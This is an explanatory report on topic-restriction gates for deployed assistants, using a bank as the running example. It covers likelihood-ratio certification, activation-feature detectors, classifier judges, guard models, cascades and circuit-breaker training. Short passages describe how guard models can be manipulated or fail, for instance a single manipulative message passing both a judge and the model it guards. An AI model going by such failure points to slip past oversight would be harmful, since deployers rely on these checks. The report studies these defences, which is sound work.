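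Computing the ratio takes fairly little computation because the gate passes each request through both models without generating text, unless it scores an answer. For most of their fine-tuning, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A bank could therefore store the base model once and compute both likelihoods by switching the added weights on and off. The experiments used graphics cards with 24 to 32 GB of memory for the smaller models and 80 GB for the 13-billion-parameter ones.

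### A likelihood ratio with a guarantee

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, apply a likelihood ratio to the assistant's answer and use it to limit how often the assistant can give any particular off-topic answer. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model G, trained from scratch on permitted text only, to the assistant's main model L. For a prompt x, L drafts an answer y of N tokens, and the gate releases it only if:

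L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

The bank chooses the constant k. If a draft fails, L generates another, and the assistant declines after T failed attempts. In any one attempt, the probability of releasing y is either zero or at most the right-hand side, so over T attempts it is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). The prompt doesn't appear in this limit because G isn't given the prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L more likely to write some Python function, the gate becomes more likely to reject that function.

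On medical questions, VALID limited the probability of each off-topic answer in a test sample to 10⁻⁵ while rejecting 15% of permitted answers. That limit reduced the assistant's score on the medical benchmark PubMedQA from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a stricter limit of 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%.

The guarantee limits the probability of only one exact wording at a time, but the same Python function can appear in millions of versions with different variable names and comments. If a million versions each have a limit of 10⁻⁵, their combined limit is 10, which is no restriction because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all off-topic answers is intractable, so they report the worst case in a finite sample.

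G also makes errors because its input doesn't include the prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year." This is a good reply when the question is about tax returns but not when it is about how often to shower, and G treats it the same way in both cases. A bank's assistant could answer "Yes, that's a good idea" to the index-fund question, and the answer alone wouldn't reveal that it was investment advice. Longer answers that repeat the subject of the question would reduce this problem.

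Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, found a much higher rate of false refusals for VALID. With chat logs as the off-topic sample, it rejected more than half of permitted answers at every meaningfully strict limit. They also measured a PubMedQA score of 31.8% at 10⁻⁵, less than half of what Emde and colleagues reported. The different off-topic sample may explain the gap, since the answer in that sample with the loosest limit determines how strict k must be.

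Their replacement, PRISM, starts from a pre-trained guide and trains it on both permitted and off-topic answers. The best version, which trains the guide as an ordinary classifier, scored 72.4% on PubMedQA at both limits, almost the same as the unrestricted model's 72.5%. It also separated medical answers from two sets of chat logs with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998. But the medical answers came from a dataset of biomedical research questions, so they differed from the chat logs in style as well as subject. PRISM's results are therefore better evidence about plainly off-topic answers than about answers on adjacent topics.

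### From activations to a list of features

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token in a request. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) reports that these activations consistently separate queries by subject across several models and prompt wordings. A deployer can train a probe on these activations using labelled off-topic requests, but Shaheen and Mendelson use only permitted text.

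Their detector relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Each list here has about 16,000 features. Many respond to something recognisable, such as business acquisitions, and a public database, Neuronpedia, supplies short descriptions of them. The detector processes a text as follows:

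1. It runs the text through a Gemma 2 model and converts the activations at each layer into features.
2. It averages each feature over all the tokens and removes features that are active in a large share of all text.
3. It keeps the ten strongest remaining features at each layer and ignores their exact strengths.
4. It checks how often permitted texts had the same pairs of features in adjacent layers.

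Let C(i, j) be the number of permitted texts with feature i among the top ten at one layer and feature j among the top ten at the next. Let N(i) be the sum of C(i, j) over all j, and D the number of features. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

The small constant α keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. Ten features at each of two layers make 100 pairs. The detector averages −log p(j | i) over those pairs and then over all the layers. A high average means the text follows unfamiliar routes through the model.

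Suppose a feature for payment cards appears in 100 of the bank's permitted requests, and each request contributes ten pairs, so N = 1,000. In 40 of those requests, a feature for lost objects follows at the next layer. With α = 1 and D = 16,000, that pair adds 6.0 to the sum. A pair never seen in permitted requests, such as payment cards followed by programming, adds 9.7.

Using the transitions between features works better than using the features alone. A simpler version only checked which features or adjacent pairs had appeared in permitted text. Its average AUROC was 0.84 with single features and 0.92 with pairs, and sequences of three gave no further improvement. More elaborate sequence models did no better than the simple transition probabilities, but the autoencoders improved detection considerably. On AG News, the same kind of sequence model averaged 0.91 on sparse features and 0.75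 on raw activations.

### Transitions against the likelihood ratio

Shaheen and Mendelson compared their detector with the likelihood ratio on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The AG News figures below are averages over its four topics.

| Permitted and off-topic texts | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups and IMDB | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
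| AG News | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The ratio performs better on far-OOD texts, and the transition method performs clearly better on AG News. Style may explain part of this. Fine-tuning on business news probably makes all news writing more likely, which helps the ratio reject film reviews but also leads it to accept sports reports. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio also does well on ROSTD and SNIPS, where in-distribution and OOD texts share a style.

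The ratio may also be stronger than this comparison suggests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had obtained 0.917 on CLINC150 and 0.993 on SNIPS with Llama 2 7B, higher than with either Gemma model. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so the ranking could change with newer ones.

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the transition method's poor result on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse for 150 specific intents. Many intents activate overlapping sets of features, so the permitted routes are too broad to exclude anything reliably. They suggest that the 9B model does better there because it can represent more. But it did worse on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS, so extra capacity doesn't reliably help this detector.

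They also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.013 for the 2B model on CLINC150. This is almost certainly an error, because even the worst possible ranking, with every off-topic query below every permitted one, would score about 0.10 on the standard test set.

A bank's scope is much narrower than CLINC150's, which should make detection easier. But the bank needs the detector to separate questions about savings accounts from questions about index funds, and the AG News result doesn't show that the features are fine-grained enough for that.

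### Business news and technology news

The detector accepted the technology article about Gateway's loss as business news. It also made the reverse mistake when technology was the permitted topic, accepting business articles about a Microsoft messaging server and about the mobile operator Cingular upgrading its data network.

These articles do belong to both subjects, but Shaheen and Mendelson chose the ones the detector accepted most confidently and didn't count how many of its other errors involve a real overlap. A bank can also less easily attribute such errors to the labels, because its policy excludes the index-fund question even though it is also about savings.

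The detector's main advantage over the likelihood ratio is that its features have readable descriptions, so a deployer can look for the reason behind a decision. For the Gateway article, Shaheen and Mendelson list a move from acquisitions and financial transactions to financial metrics. But the pairs they list are those with the highest −log p, which are the least typical and raise the score, so they don't explain why the article's score was low. Some descriptions are also puzzling. For example, the Microsoft article supposedly activated a feature for electron interactions and superconductivity. A bank could use such descriptions to investigate a pattern of false refusals, but it shouldn't give them to a customer as the reason for a refusal.

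Other detectors use activations to monitor models that specialise in one field. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) places monitors on the layers that LoRA adds during fine-tuning, to filter out questions beyond the model's competence. *Be responsible in your answers! Monitoring out-of-domain behaviors in domain-specific LLMs*, by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), introduces DomainMonitor, which analyses a specialist model's hidden states and suggests when the model should decline, for example when a programming model starts to answer a medical question. They report high rejection rates for such behaviour, but a bank would also need to know the rate of false refusals.

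### Who can run these detectors

| Detector | Access and data it needs |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Class probabilities and labelled permitted requests |
| Energy | Logits and labelled permitted requests |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities for the request from a base model and its fine-tuned copy |
| VALID | Token probabilities for the answer from the assistant's own model, and a separate guide model |
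| Feature transitions | Activations from every layer, and a trained sparse autoencoder for each |
| DomainMonitor | Hidden states of the specialist model that answers |

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use any of these, although the transition method is practical only if someone has already trained autoencoders for that model. A bank that rents a closed model usually can't see its activations or change its weights directly, which rules out DomainMonitor. Such a bank can use VALID only if the provider returns the probability of each token in the answer.

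But the gate can use a different model from the assistant. Confidence, energy, the likelihood ratio on requests and the transition method all score the customer's text, so the bank can run them on a small open model placed in front of a rented one. The autoencoders that the transition method needs already exist for Gemma 2 2B. The bank would have to host this second model and run it on every message, including the large majority that are permitted.

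## Classifiers that read the scope description with the request

Most of the detectors described so far have to be built separately for each deployer from its own permitted requests. If the bank were cleared to discuss investments, it would have to collect new examples and refit its gate. A gate of the form F(S, U) takes both the scope description S and the user's message U as input. The bank could then edit a sentence in S, and the same classifier should begin to accept questions about index funds.

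To learn whether a request fits a scope description, the classifier needs training pairs from many different scopes. A recipe request is on-topic when paired with a cookery assistant's system prompt and off-topic when paired with a bank's, so the classifier can't succeed by learning which requests are unusual in general. The open-set problem remains, because a new deployer's description may be unlike any in the training data, and the classifier then has to handle an unfamiliar scope as well as unfamiliar requests.

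### Bi-encoders, cross-encoders and judges

Three designs are common, and they differ in when the two texts meet.

| Design | Input | Work for each new message |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | S and U, encoded separately | Encode U and compare it with a stored encoding of S |
| Cross-encoder | S and U, joined into one text | Process both again from the start |
| Language model as judge | Instructions, S, U and often the earlier conversation | Process all of it, then generate a verdict |

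A bi-encoder encodes S without the user's request. If the bank's description ends with "never discuss investments", the word "investments" may pull the encoding towards the questions the bank excludes. In a cross-encoder, every word of the request can interact with every word of the description, so the model can relate "index fund" to "never". The bi-encoder that Chua and colleagues built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency is a compromise that encodes the two texts separately, then adds layers in which each encoding can draw on the other before a small classifier makes the decision.

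On a Tesla T4, a modest data-centre graphics card, their bi-encoder took 27 milliseconds per pair and their cross-encoder took 31. The cross-encoder is nearly as fast, so text length matters more than speed when choosing between them. The researchers recommend the bi-encoder for long system prompts, since its underlying model can read about 8,000 tokens, and the cross-encoder for shorter text.

A judge needs a prompt but no training. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) gives an example whose permitted topics are cats and dogs. The judge runs at the same time as the assistant, and the program releases the assistant's answer only if the judge returns "allowed". The user therefore waits only as long as the slower call takes. This saves time but not money. In the sample run, the assistant had already answered a message about horses when the program withheld the answer, so the deployer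 paid for both calls. A bank could avoid paying for withheld answers by running the judge first.

OpenAI also warns that a judge has the same weaknesses as the model it guards, so one manipulative message could get past both. Some of its customers show the judge only the latest message, to avoid errors caused by long conversations. The judge then can't interpret a follow-up such as "And the other one?", which depends on earlier messages.

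### A test on 17,201 synthetic pairs

Chua and colleagues wanted a gate that worked before launch, when a deployer has no user messages to learn from. They defined "off-topic" and listed awkward cases, such as very short messages and messages in several languages. They then had GPT-4o write system prompts and, for each one, on-topic and off-topic user prompts. To increase variety, they varied the instructions and added random seed words. This produced two million pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off-topic. They fine-tuned the two classifiers on a much smaller subset and tested them on 17,201 held-out pairs.

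The last column below is worked out from the reported precision and recall, assuming that half of the test pairs were off-topic.

| Approach | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Permitted requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse in its own prompt | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6% |
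| GPT-4o mini told to refuse in its own prompt | – | 0.85 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1% |
| ColBERT, a search model | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 28% |
| Cross-encoder, not fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 82% |

The first and last rows use the same network. Before fine-tuning, it scored how similar two texts are in meaning. Permitted requests such as "I've lost my card" have little similarity to a bank's system prompt, so the network declined most of them. Reading both texts together helps little until the network is trained to classify whether a request falls within the described scope.

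Cosine similarity's recall of 0.42 understates its performance because it comes from one strict threshold. If the scores for permitted and off-topic requests were bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean that a lower refusal threshold could catch about 81% of off-topic requests while declining 19% of permitted ones. That is still far worse than the fine-tuned classifiers.

The gap between 1% and 5% in the last column matters when off-topic requests are rare. If they make up 2% of messages, as in the earlier example, about two-thirds of the fine-tuned cross-encoder's refusals would be right, but only 28% of the separate judge's.

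Chua and colleagues also found the cross-encoder well calibrated on a test set that was half off-topic, meaning that about 70% of the pairs it scored at 0.7 were off-topic. But if only 2% of a bank's traffic is off-topic and nothing else changes, a message scored at 0.5 has a 2% chance of being off-topic, and the score has to reach 0.98 for the chance to be 50%. Deployers at the agency, which has used the gate internally since September 2024, typically set thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Those thresholds may suit them, but at the bank a score of 0.6 wouldn't mean that a message is probably off-topic.

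A synthetic test of this kind can show that a classifier has learned the intended relation across many scopes, and it can rank methods on that basis, but it can't show how the classifier treats real users. One model, GPT-4o, wrote both the scopes and the requests, and the labels came from the instructions it was given. Any habit of GPT-4o's that gives away an off-topic request is therefore present in both the training and test data. Pairs written by other models partly test for this. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, recall fell modestly, to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder, but these pairs still come from a language model following instructions. The off-topic examples that Chua and colleagues describe, such as requests for a Python program or talk about hobbies, are also mostly far from the permitted subject, so the 0.99 is weak evidence about closer requests, such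 as those about index funds.

### Harmful prompts and real queries

To test on outside prompts, Chua and colleagues paired harmful prompts from existing collections with random system prompts from their own data. Nearly every such pair is off-topic.

| Collection | Recall, cross-encoder | Recall, bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Localised harmful prompts | 0.74 | 0.86 |

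The cross-encoder missed 17% to 26% of off-topic requests in these collections, compared with 1% on the synthetic test, and the bi-encoder now missed fewer than it did. A deployer who had chosen between them based on the synthetic results would have picked the wrong one for this data. However, the collections contain almost no permitted requests, so the bi-encoder may just refuse more requests of both kinds.

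JailbreakBench also contains harmless prompts, and on it the cross-encoder had an AUROC of 0.80 and the bi-encoder 0.92. These figures are hard to interpret because a harmless prompt paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too, so a perfect topic classifier would reject it. The test appears to have counted harmless prompts as permitted, in which case correct rejections lowered the score.

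A better test uses real messages to one assistant. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, did this at JPMorgan with a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. Their test set has 200 real queries labelled by people, 46 of them off-topic. They report accuracy and macro F1, which averages the F1 for off-topic queries and the F1 for permitted ones. Because the test set is small, these two numbers are enough to recover roughly what each gate did:

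| Gate | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Off-topic caught (of 46) | Permitted declined (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 0.72 | 0.45 | About 2 | About 12 |
| Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.76 | 0.66 | About 22 | About 24 |

The untrained model has the highest accuracy because it accepts everything. Of the three models, only the trained one is useful as a filter, and it still misses about half of the off-topic queries and declines about one in six permitted queries.

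GPT-5.2 caught almost nothing, which is surprising because a much weaker model had caught 99% of Chua and colleagues' synthetic off-topic requests. One likely reason is the judge's prompt. Lakara and colleagues had another language model write it to avoid favouring any model through clever wording, and the prompt may have conveyed the topic definition poorly. The people labelling the queries may also have followed distinctions that the definition left out. The result is therefore weak evidence against judges in general, but it is a good reason to test a judge's prompt on labelled traffic before relying on it.

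The trained model learned from 250 real permitted queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. One language model wrote the synthetic queries, and a second tried to tell them from real ones and explained the differences it found. A third component then rewrote the first model's instructions to remove those differences. When Lakara and colleagues skipped this loop and used queries generated in a single pass, macro F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.45, barely above the score for accepting every query. The realism of synthetic data therefore seems to matter a good deal, though 46 off-topic test queries are too few to establish how much.

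### What the current products return

NVIDIA offers a ready-made classifier, Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control. This 8-billion-parameter model reads a system instruction and the conversation through the user's latest message, then outputs "on-topic" or "off-topic". The instruction can list permitted topics or prohibited ones. NVIDIA's sample instruction prohibits discussion of travel, and the model flags a question about beaches in Barcelona. Because the model reads the whole conversation, it may correctly classify messages that depend on earlier turns.

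The model's training data, from *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), covers 540 synthetic instructions. NVIDIA tests the model on banking, a domain absent from the training data, which is the right test for a classifier that has to serve new deployers. Two dialogue experts wrote the test set's 100 off-topic messages, which make up 11% of the user turns. NVIDIA's description of the model gives no scores on this set.

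OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* check is a standard model-based judge. The deployer chooses a model, describes the business scope in a sentence or two, and sets a confidence threshold, which is 0.7 in the example. The judge returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenAI recommends leaving out the judge's reasoning in production, which reduces the number of tokens the deployer pays for.

Unlike the thresholds described earlier, this one appears to apply to the judge's confidence in its verdict, whether or not it flags the message. In OpenAI's sample result, the judge does *not* flag the message and gives a confidence of 0.85. If so, raising the threshold would let through messages that the judge flagged with low confidence, but lowering it could never block a message that the judge had cleared, even with low confidence. The judge also generates the number as part of its reply, and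 nothing guarantees that verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 are right 85% of the time.

Other gates return no score. NemoGuard's documented output is only a label. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI's open-weight policy model of that name returns a verdict without a calibrated probability, and Mozilla.ai's software treats an unreadable reply as a refusal. A deployer who runs such a model on its own hardware could use the model's probability for the word "off-topic" as a score. By contrast, Shieldstral-1.0-3B, a small moderation model described in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), scores each label and has a default threshold of 0.5.

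NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports how stacking several checks affects delay and detection. The first check added about half a second and raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 83%. Further checks added little delay and brought detection close to 99%. The figures cover topic control, content safety and jailbreak detection together, so they don't show how much topic control contributed.

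### Policies with many rules

A bank's real policy is longer than "accounts, cards and payments". It might allow the assistant to explain what an index fund is but not to recommend one, unless the customer already holds the bank's own fund and asks about its fees. Several guard models released in 2025 and 2026 take policies of this kind as input. Their developers built them mainly to enforce safety rules, but restricting topics is a similar task. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that adding topic-following dialogues to a guard model's training data raised its average F1 on two custom-policy benchmarks from 0.871 to 0.893.

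NVIDIA trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on the same kind of data. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same two benchmarks. It averaged an F1 of 0.85 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. Without the reasoning, it took about 33 milliseconds to judge a text against a policy, so a small judge on good hardware need not be much slower than a cross-encoder. Singh and colleagues suggest keeping the reasoning for audits.

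Such models did less well in an outside test. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty and asked models to list every rule that each conversation broke. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | The same, in invented terminology |
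|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Listing all the broken rules, about six per conversation, is much harder than deciding whether to accept a message, so a topic gate would make fewer errors than were measured here. The results are still useful because they show that the specialised guard handles separate rules but performs far worse when one rule can override another. Most of the lost performance returns when someone has already gathered the relevant parts of the policy around each rule, but the guard then needs one call per rule, an average of 29 per policy at the middle level.

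A common error on the independent rules was keyword matching. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a statement that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or denied. A bank's gate could make the same error and reject "I don't want investment advice, just tell me my savings balance".

*AdaGuard* (2026) reports better results with long policies. On the AdaptiveSafety test set, its 8-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 88.4% when the policy contained 51 to 100 rules, and it named exactly the right rules in 77.2% of cases. Outside that test set, it was less accurate than an older guard, DynaGuard-8B, which had an accuracy of 80.1%. Yet on SafePyramid, DynaGuard-8B almost never named exactly the right rules, even when it judged one rule at a time. Scores for these models depend so heavily on the test that a deployer can learn little from them about how well a model would apply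 its own policy.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a language model

A judge is the most flexible of these gates and usually the most expensive, and most messages don't need it. In a cascade, a cheap detector settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built one for a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. It processes a message as follows:

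1. A small classifier, DistilBERT, ranks the permitted intents by how well they fit the message.
2. A clustering method tries to rebuild the message's embedding from representative training examples. The rebuilding error serves as the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's top intent.
4. If it is above the threshold, Llama 3.1 8B reads descriptions of the top three intents and either picks one or declares the message out of scope.

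Zaera and colleagues fine-tune the language model without off-topic examples. For each permitted message in the training set, they add a copy with three wrong intents as options and "out of scope" as the correct answer.

They tested the cascade on real messages to three chatbots (one selling mattresses, one selling fitness supplements and one supporting an online game) and on 6,492 messages to their own system. The F1 scores below cover both permitted intents and out-of-scope messages.

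| Share sent to the language model | Three chatbots, fine-tuned | Own system, fine-tuned | Own system, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| Moderate | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| High | 0.761 | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Sending every message to the fine-tuned language model worked no better than sending only some. Without fine-tuning, the company's own system got worse with each additional message sent to the language model, because the model's answers replaced those of a classifier that was better at recognizing the intents. When every message went to the language model, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages that the company's system caught from 40% to 70%, while precision stayed at about 51%.

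Zaera and colleagues report how many messages reach the language model judge but do not report measured savings in time or money. If the detector takes c₁ seconds or dollars per message, the judge takes c₂, and a share ρ of messages goes to the judge, the average per message is c₁ + ρc₂. The delay is uneven because users with unusual messages wait for both the detector and the judge.

A cascade can also reduce false refusals. The earlier gate catches 95% of off-topic messages and wrongly declines 5% of permitted ones, so when 2% of 10,000 messages are off-topic, only 28% of its refusals are correct. Suppose a detector that needs little compute runs first and clears 90% of permitted messages and, by mistake, 10% of off-topic ones. The gate then receives only 1,160 messages. It stops 171 off-topic messages and declines 49 permitted ones, so 78% of its refusals are correct. This estimate is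 optimistic because the permitted messages that reach the gate are the unusual ones, such as the toddler message. If the gate wrongly declined 20% of those, only 47% of its refusals would be correct.

However, the judge never receives off-topic messages that the detector clears. On the fitness-supplement chatbot, the strictest routing sent only 70% of out-of-scope messages to the language model, so the system answered the other 30% as if they were permitted. A lightweight detector would confidently clear an index-fund question that resembles the bank's savings questions.

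### Filtering before retrieval, and repairing refusals

Two assistants described in 2026 run their topic check before they search any documents. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, has an assistant for researchers who submit data. Chithari, Young and colleagues (2026) report in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* that the archive's US branch received about 19,000 messages from these researchers in 2025. A short call to GPT-4.1-mini first classifies each message sent to the assistant as on-topic or off-topic. The check permits greetings and questions about submitting and validating structures, data formats, policies and structural biology methods. It declines sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam.

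The excluded requests look like messages people really send, and they have little in common with the recipes and Python scripts in most test sets. A message that passes the filter can still contain a question the documents don't cover. The system prompt therefore includes instructions for the answering model to admit that it lacks the information and direct the user to a feedback form that reaches staff. The two checks separate out-of-scope requests from in-scope questions that the documents don't answer, which the railway assistant's single similarity score could not do. Chithari and colleagues don't report the filter's error rate.

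The boundary is harder to draw for the University of South Carolina's assistant, which answers questions about academic policy but must not recommend courses, speculate about how the university will decide a case, or handle personal data. Students naturally mix these adjacent topics with permitted ones. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, found that under strict rules, students who asked legitimate policy questions often got a bare refusal because they had used a word associated with a forbidden topic.

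Their remedy is to suggest another wording. After declining a message as out of scope, the system extracts its keywords and searches the published policies for them. If it finds a match, it writes one or more permitted versions of the question and shows them as buttons. A student who asks "Which electives should I take to finish my minor?" might see "Which electives count towards the minor?" Clicking a button submits the new question through the normal process, so the scope limits don't change. The search and rewriting add about 150 milliseconds to the refusal, while an average reply takes 2.8 seconds. Torkian and Zhou have not yet tested whether students click on the suggestions or find them useful.

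In a test on 30 queries, the system refused 12 of 14 unsafe requests and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. These counts exclude one query that it declined only because it found no documents. With only 14 unsafe requests, the true refusal rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%.

A bank could use the same method to turn the index-fund question into one about its savings accounts. The method would help less when the gate wrongly rejects a permitted message. A keyword search would not match "toddler posted my plastic down a drain, what now" to the bank's page on lost cards, so that customer would still get a bare refusal.

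## Training the assistant itself to stay in scope

Instead of using a separate gate, a deployer can train the assistant itself to decline off-topic requests. This avoids running a second model on every message. It could also let the assistant handle parts of a message differently, for example by freezing a customer's card but declining to write a birthday poem requested in the same message. But the deployer needs access to the model's weights, or a provider that offers training as a service, and has to retrain whenever the policy changes. Most of these methods also have no threshold to adjust if customers complain about refusals. The main risk is that training makes the assistant worse at its permitted tasks. A separate gate avoids this risk because it doesn't change the assistant's weights.

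Yunis and colleagues compared six methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They took prompts from a public collection of language tasks and grouped them into categories such as summarisation, judging the sentiment of a review, and "program execution" (working out the result of a described function). In each experiment they permitted some categories, used others as examples of what to decline, and tested the model on both groups and on categories absent from training. They usually trained on 2,048 permitted and 2,048 rejected prompts.

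### Six methods

The system prompt names the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other five methods keep this prompt during both training and use.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give a specified response to each training prompt. That response is the dataset's answer for a permitted prompt and the fixed refusal for a rejected one.

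Preference optimisation gives the model two responses to each prompt, the dataset's answer and a refusal, and trains it to favour the answer on permitted prompts and the refusal on rejected ones. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Yunis and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

A probe leaves the model unchanged. It averages the activations over a prompt's tokens at each layer and joins the averages into one vector. A small trained network then uses that vector to label the prompt as permitted or rejected, and the model answers only permitted prompts.

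Circuit breakers come from safety research. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed them to stop a model from completing harmful answers. Let h be the original model's activations for a prompt at certain layers, and h′ the activations of the model in training. There are two losses:

L_keep = ‖h′ − h‖², for permitted prompts

L_reject = max(0, cos(h′, h)), for rejected prompts

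At the start h′ equals h, so the first loss is 0 and the second is 1. To reduce the second loss, training turns the activations for rejected prompts until they are at right angles to the original ones. For example, if h is (3, 4), an h′ of (4, −3) brings the second loss to 0. The later layers then lack the information needed to produce a sensible answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two. In Zou and colleagues' example, the weight on L_reject falls by half during training, while the weight on L_keep rises from zero until the two are equal.

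A model trained this way doesn't politely refuse off-topic requests. When Yunis and colleagues asked a model restricted to sentiment analysis to write a letter to a younger self, it mostly repeated "words" and "TV". A bank would need extra software to detect such output and replace it with a proper refusal.

The sixth method applies supervised fine-tuning and then circuit breakers. It is meant to combine the better answers that fine-tuning produces with the stronger rejection that circuit breakers provide.

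### Unseen tasks and permitted tasks

Yunis and colleagues used Mistral 7B and two opposite scopes in their main test of assistants with several permitted tasks. The first scope permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarisation and dialogue, and used mathematics and program execution as the rejected examples. The second swapped the two groups. In both cases the unseen tasks were question answering and a collection of general requests, such as recipes. Each cell below gives the result for the language scope, then for the mathematics and programming scope.

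| Method | Answer quality | Permitted tasks declined | Seen task types rejected | Unseen task types rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.28 / 0.52 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.78 |
| Probe | – | 0.19 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
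| Circuit breakers | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.16 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.64 |

Every trained method rejected at least 95% of the task types it had seen, so testing only those would have made them all look nearly perfect. Fine-tuning for the language scope rejected only 28% of unseen types, fewer than the system prompt did without any training.

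The methods that reject the most unseen tasks also tend to decline more permitted ones. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are off-topic and of unfamiliar kinds. At the rates for the language scope, the fine-tuned model would stop 56 of the off-topic messages and wrongly decline about 100 permitted ones. The probe would stop 182 but wrongly decline about 1,860. The probe's trade-off is much better for the mathematics and programming scope, where it would stop 186 and wrongly decline about 390.

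Circuit breakers decline almost exactly the same permitted tasks as the system prompt, because L_keep preserves the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning does better on permitted tasks because it trains the model to answer them. However, the gain in answer quality may be less useful than it looks, because for most tasks the score measures how closely the wording matches the dataset's answers, and the fine-tuned model was trained on answers from the same datasets. A bank would also have to check the model's answers for accuracy.

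The measure of refusal is also rough. For methods other than the probe, Yunis and colleagues looked for expressions such as "cannot" or "sorry" in the first 30 characters of the response, and for repeated text with circuit breakers. A model that replied "Let's get back to your film review" would count as answering. However, the checks agreed almost perfectly with human judgement on small samples of responses.

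### Why variety in the rejected examples matters

Fine-tuning did poorly because of the open-set problem. The rejected examples have to represent everything out of scope, and here they covered only a small part of it. The training data paired language tasks with answers, and mathematics and programming tasks with refusals. "Refuse mathematics and programming" fits those examples as well as "refuse everything except these six language tasks", and the training loss doesn't favour the second rule. Question answering is more like the permitted tasks than like mathematics, so it isn't surprising that the model often answered those questions.

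Yunis and colleagues tested this by spreading the same number of rejected prompts over more and more task types. Fine-tuned models became much better at rejecting unseen tasks, even though each type contributed fewer examples. A bank should therefore get better results from training on 2,000 examples drawn from cookery, politics, homework and dozens of other subjects than on 2,000 requests for code. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

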